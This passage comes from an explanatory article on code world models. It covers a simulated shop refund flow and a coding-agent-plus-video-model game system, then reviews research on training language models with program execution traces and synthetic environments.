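        "to_card":   after["paid_to_card"] - state["paid_to_card"],
    }
    reply = language_model(history, offer, facts)   # free text
    accepted = classify(reply) == "accepts"
    return (after if accepted else state), reply
```

For the $40 gift-card order, the program finds that the order is eligible and that $40 would go to store credit and nothing to a card. The language model receives these facts along with the conversation. If it predicts that the customer will say "Fine, I'll take the credit", the function returns the state after the refund. If it predicts "No, I want it back on my card", the state doesn't change. The language model therefore can't predict a refund to the card, even when it predicts that the customer will demand one.

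Once a developer has added the new 14-day return window to the program, the facts given to the language model show that this order isn't eligible, so the model can predict without retraining that the customer will be disappointed.

This case is harder than the card game's descriptions because the free text affects the state. The customer's answer determines whether the refund happens, so something has to classify each reply as an acceptance or a refusal. "I suppose that's OK, but can I speak to someone?" could count as either. Errors can therefore come from the refund rules, the predicted reply or the classification of that reply.

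The shop can test the refund rules on old orders and the sorting on old conversations that people have labeled. Testing the predicted customer replies requires statistics. Suppose the customers simulated by the language model accept store credit in 70% of conversations, and 60 of the next 100 real customers accept it. The real rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so even 100 conversations are only weak evidence that the model overestimates acceptance.

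### A coding agent for the world, a video model for the picture

Physical and game worlds need images as well as text. In *Code World Model*, the 2026 paper subtitled "Coding Agent as World Brain", Chen, Lin and Zhang use code to determine what happens and a video model to show it. Their main example is a game in which a player assassinates the ruler of a city:

1. The coding agent reads the current state and works out the consequences. It might put the city into a state of emergency, change the goals of rival factions and write new code for street patrols.
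2. The program then runs by itself, updating positions, collisions and damage many times a second. The agent steps in only when a goal changes or the existing rules don't cover a situation.
3. A simple renderer turns the state into a rough video of basic shapes, which the paper calls a proxy. It shows where everything is and how the camera moves, but no textures or fine detail.
4. The video model receives the proxy and a text description and generates the finished video.

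The system uses the proxy because, in tests, recent video models given text descriptions couldn't follow precise movements of characters and cameras. A more detailed proxy would give more control, but the coding agent would have to maintain the extra detail, such as the position of every joint in a running character's body, and current agents can't do that reliably.

To teach a video model to follow proxies, the team recorded about 5.6 hours of *Grand Theft Auto V* and built a matching proxy for each frame from the game's data. They then fine-tuned the model on 9,420 five-second clips. It learned to follow the layout and movement in new proxies, even in visual styles far from the original game. The evidence is a set of example videos, with no measured error rates.

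The prototype also did less than the assassination example suggests. The coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, started from existing code for player controls and collisions and adapted existing game scenes. A person played the resulting world and the video model rendered the recording afterwards, so no agent had to act on the generated images.

An agent that did so could encounter errors that aren't in the program. If the program keeps a gate shut but the video shows it open, the agent will plan to walk through it. The agent's judgment about consequences could also be wrong, and a replay test can't determine how a fictional city should react to an assassination. Developers can test the program and inspect the proxy. They could also run an object detector on the finished video and compare its results with the proxy, although the paper doesn't try this. For a robot, this comparison would reveal a missing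 obstacle but not an object that slides too easily, because the video model, not the proxy, determines fine physical detail.

### Moving a program's behavior into the weights

Developers can also run programs to generate many correct examples for training a language model. The trained model then makes predictions without running the programs.

Meta's *CWM*, a language model with 32 billion parameters, learned from more than 120 million Python functions in this way. The team ran each function on sample inputs and recorded the local variables before and after every line. For a small refund function, the record would look roughly like this:

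```
line:  credit = 0                 variables:  credit = 0
line:  credit = credit + price    variables:  credit = 40
line:  return credit              result:     40
```

The model sees the source code and learns to predict each line that runs and the values of the variables afterward. The training records leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as a change to a database. A model trained on them can therefore learn how a program calculates a refund without learning that the program also changes the shop's database.

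The training data also included 3 million runs in which a coding agent worked on software projects and received real replies from the computer. To separate the effects, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. All three models in the table also trained on records of code changes from GitHub.

| Added training data | Predicting a program's output | Fixing real software bugs |
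|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Line-by-line records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Line-by-line records and agent runs | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Learning what each line does made the model much better at predicting outputs but no better at fixing bugs. The agent runs did help with fixing bugs, which suggests that practice with the environment an agent will use matters more than knowing how single lines work. Even for predicting outputs, the full-size model did better when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3% correct) than when it wrote out every line (87.7%), although the reasoning took more than twice as many tokens.

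*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the model's predictions go wrong and identifies text as one weak point. On a standard test, 73% of the wrong answers involved strings, though strings made up 46% of the outputs. The likely cause is that the model reads text in chunks, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on what surrounds them. Accuracy was 25% on chains of five string operations, while the model got all 70 five-step chains right with numbers, lists and other kinds of data.

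The model failed for a different reason on long programs. Rahmani had it track five variables through up to 128 lines that only swapped their values. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, mostly because the model wrote down the wrong next line and then correctly worked out its effect. When Rahmani supplied the right line each time, the model still predicted 90% of the final states correctly after 128 lines, which by the product rule is about 99.9% accuracy per step. This is encouraging for planning, where the planner supplies the actions and the model only has to predict their results.

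Anyone who can run the program can check these predictions, but they also have little need for them. The trained model is more useful for code that can't run, for instance because a component is missing, and its predictions can't be checked this way in those cases.

### Training on many small worlds

Schwoebel and colleagues, whose earlier tests showed that their checks can accept wrong programs, want to teach models a skill that carries over to new environments. In their main experiment, each environment is an invented medical specialty. Its program draws a disease at random and generates symptoms from it, so the correct diagnosis is always known. They fine-tuned models on 60 specialties and tested them on 20 others.

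The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, improved from 37% to 66% on the new specialties. A model with 32 billion parameters went from 78% to 81%, which could be chance. In a harder version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 35% to 19% as the team replaced more of the correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The benefit therefore depended on accurate examples, not just extra practice.

These results show that the models learned to apply stated rules, not that the programs' rules are now stored in their weights, because the prompt listed the diseases and symptoms of each new specialty. The skill carried over only between similar environments. Training on a mixture of unrelated environments didn't help in new ones. Training on 164 small programming tasks lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success on a standard coding test from 78% to 70%, though its success within five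 attempts rose from 87% to 91%. Some of the researchers work for Quome, which develops the software that builds these environments, but they do report the negative results.

*EvolveScaler* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the shop. People specify how records such as orders, payments and refunds can change, and a language model turns each specification into a program. The program enforces rules such as "a refund can't exceed the unsettled part of the payment". It then generates a long history of events, a description of them in ordinary language and a question about the final state. Replaying the events in code gives the correct answer.

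The team made 117 such programs. Annotators inspected 117 random examples and found no errors, so the error rate is below about 2.6% with 95% confidence if they missed nothing. Language models find the histories hard to follow, and the median score of 14 models fell from 71.2% on the shortest to 11.3% on the longest. Training one model on 6,000 examples improved its results on all eight outside benchmarks, by 5.25 points on average.

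A mistake in the program does more harm when the program generates training data for a model. If the shop's program lacks the gift-card branch, it will generate thousands of examples that send gift-card refunds to bank cards. Correcting the program later won't correct a model that has already learned from them. The shop should have someone check the rules before training starts. It should also keep the program afterwards to generate new orders and compare the trained model's answers with the program's. That comparison shows whether the model learned the program's rules, but the shop needs real orders to check whether those rules match its own.
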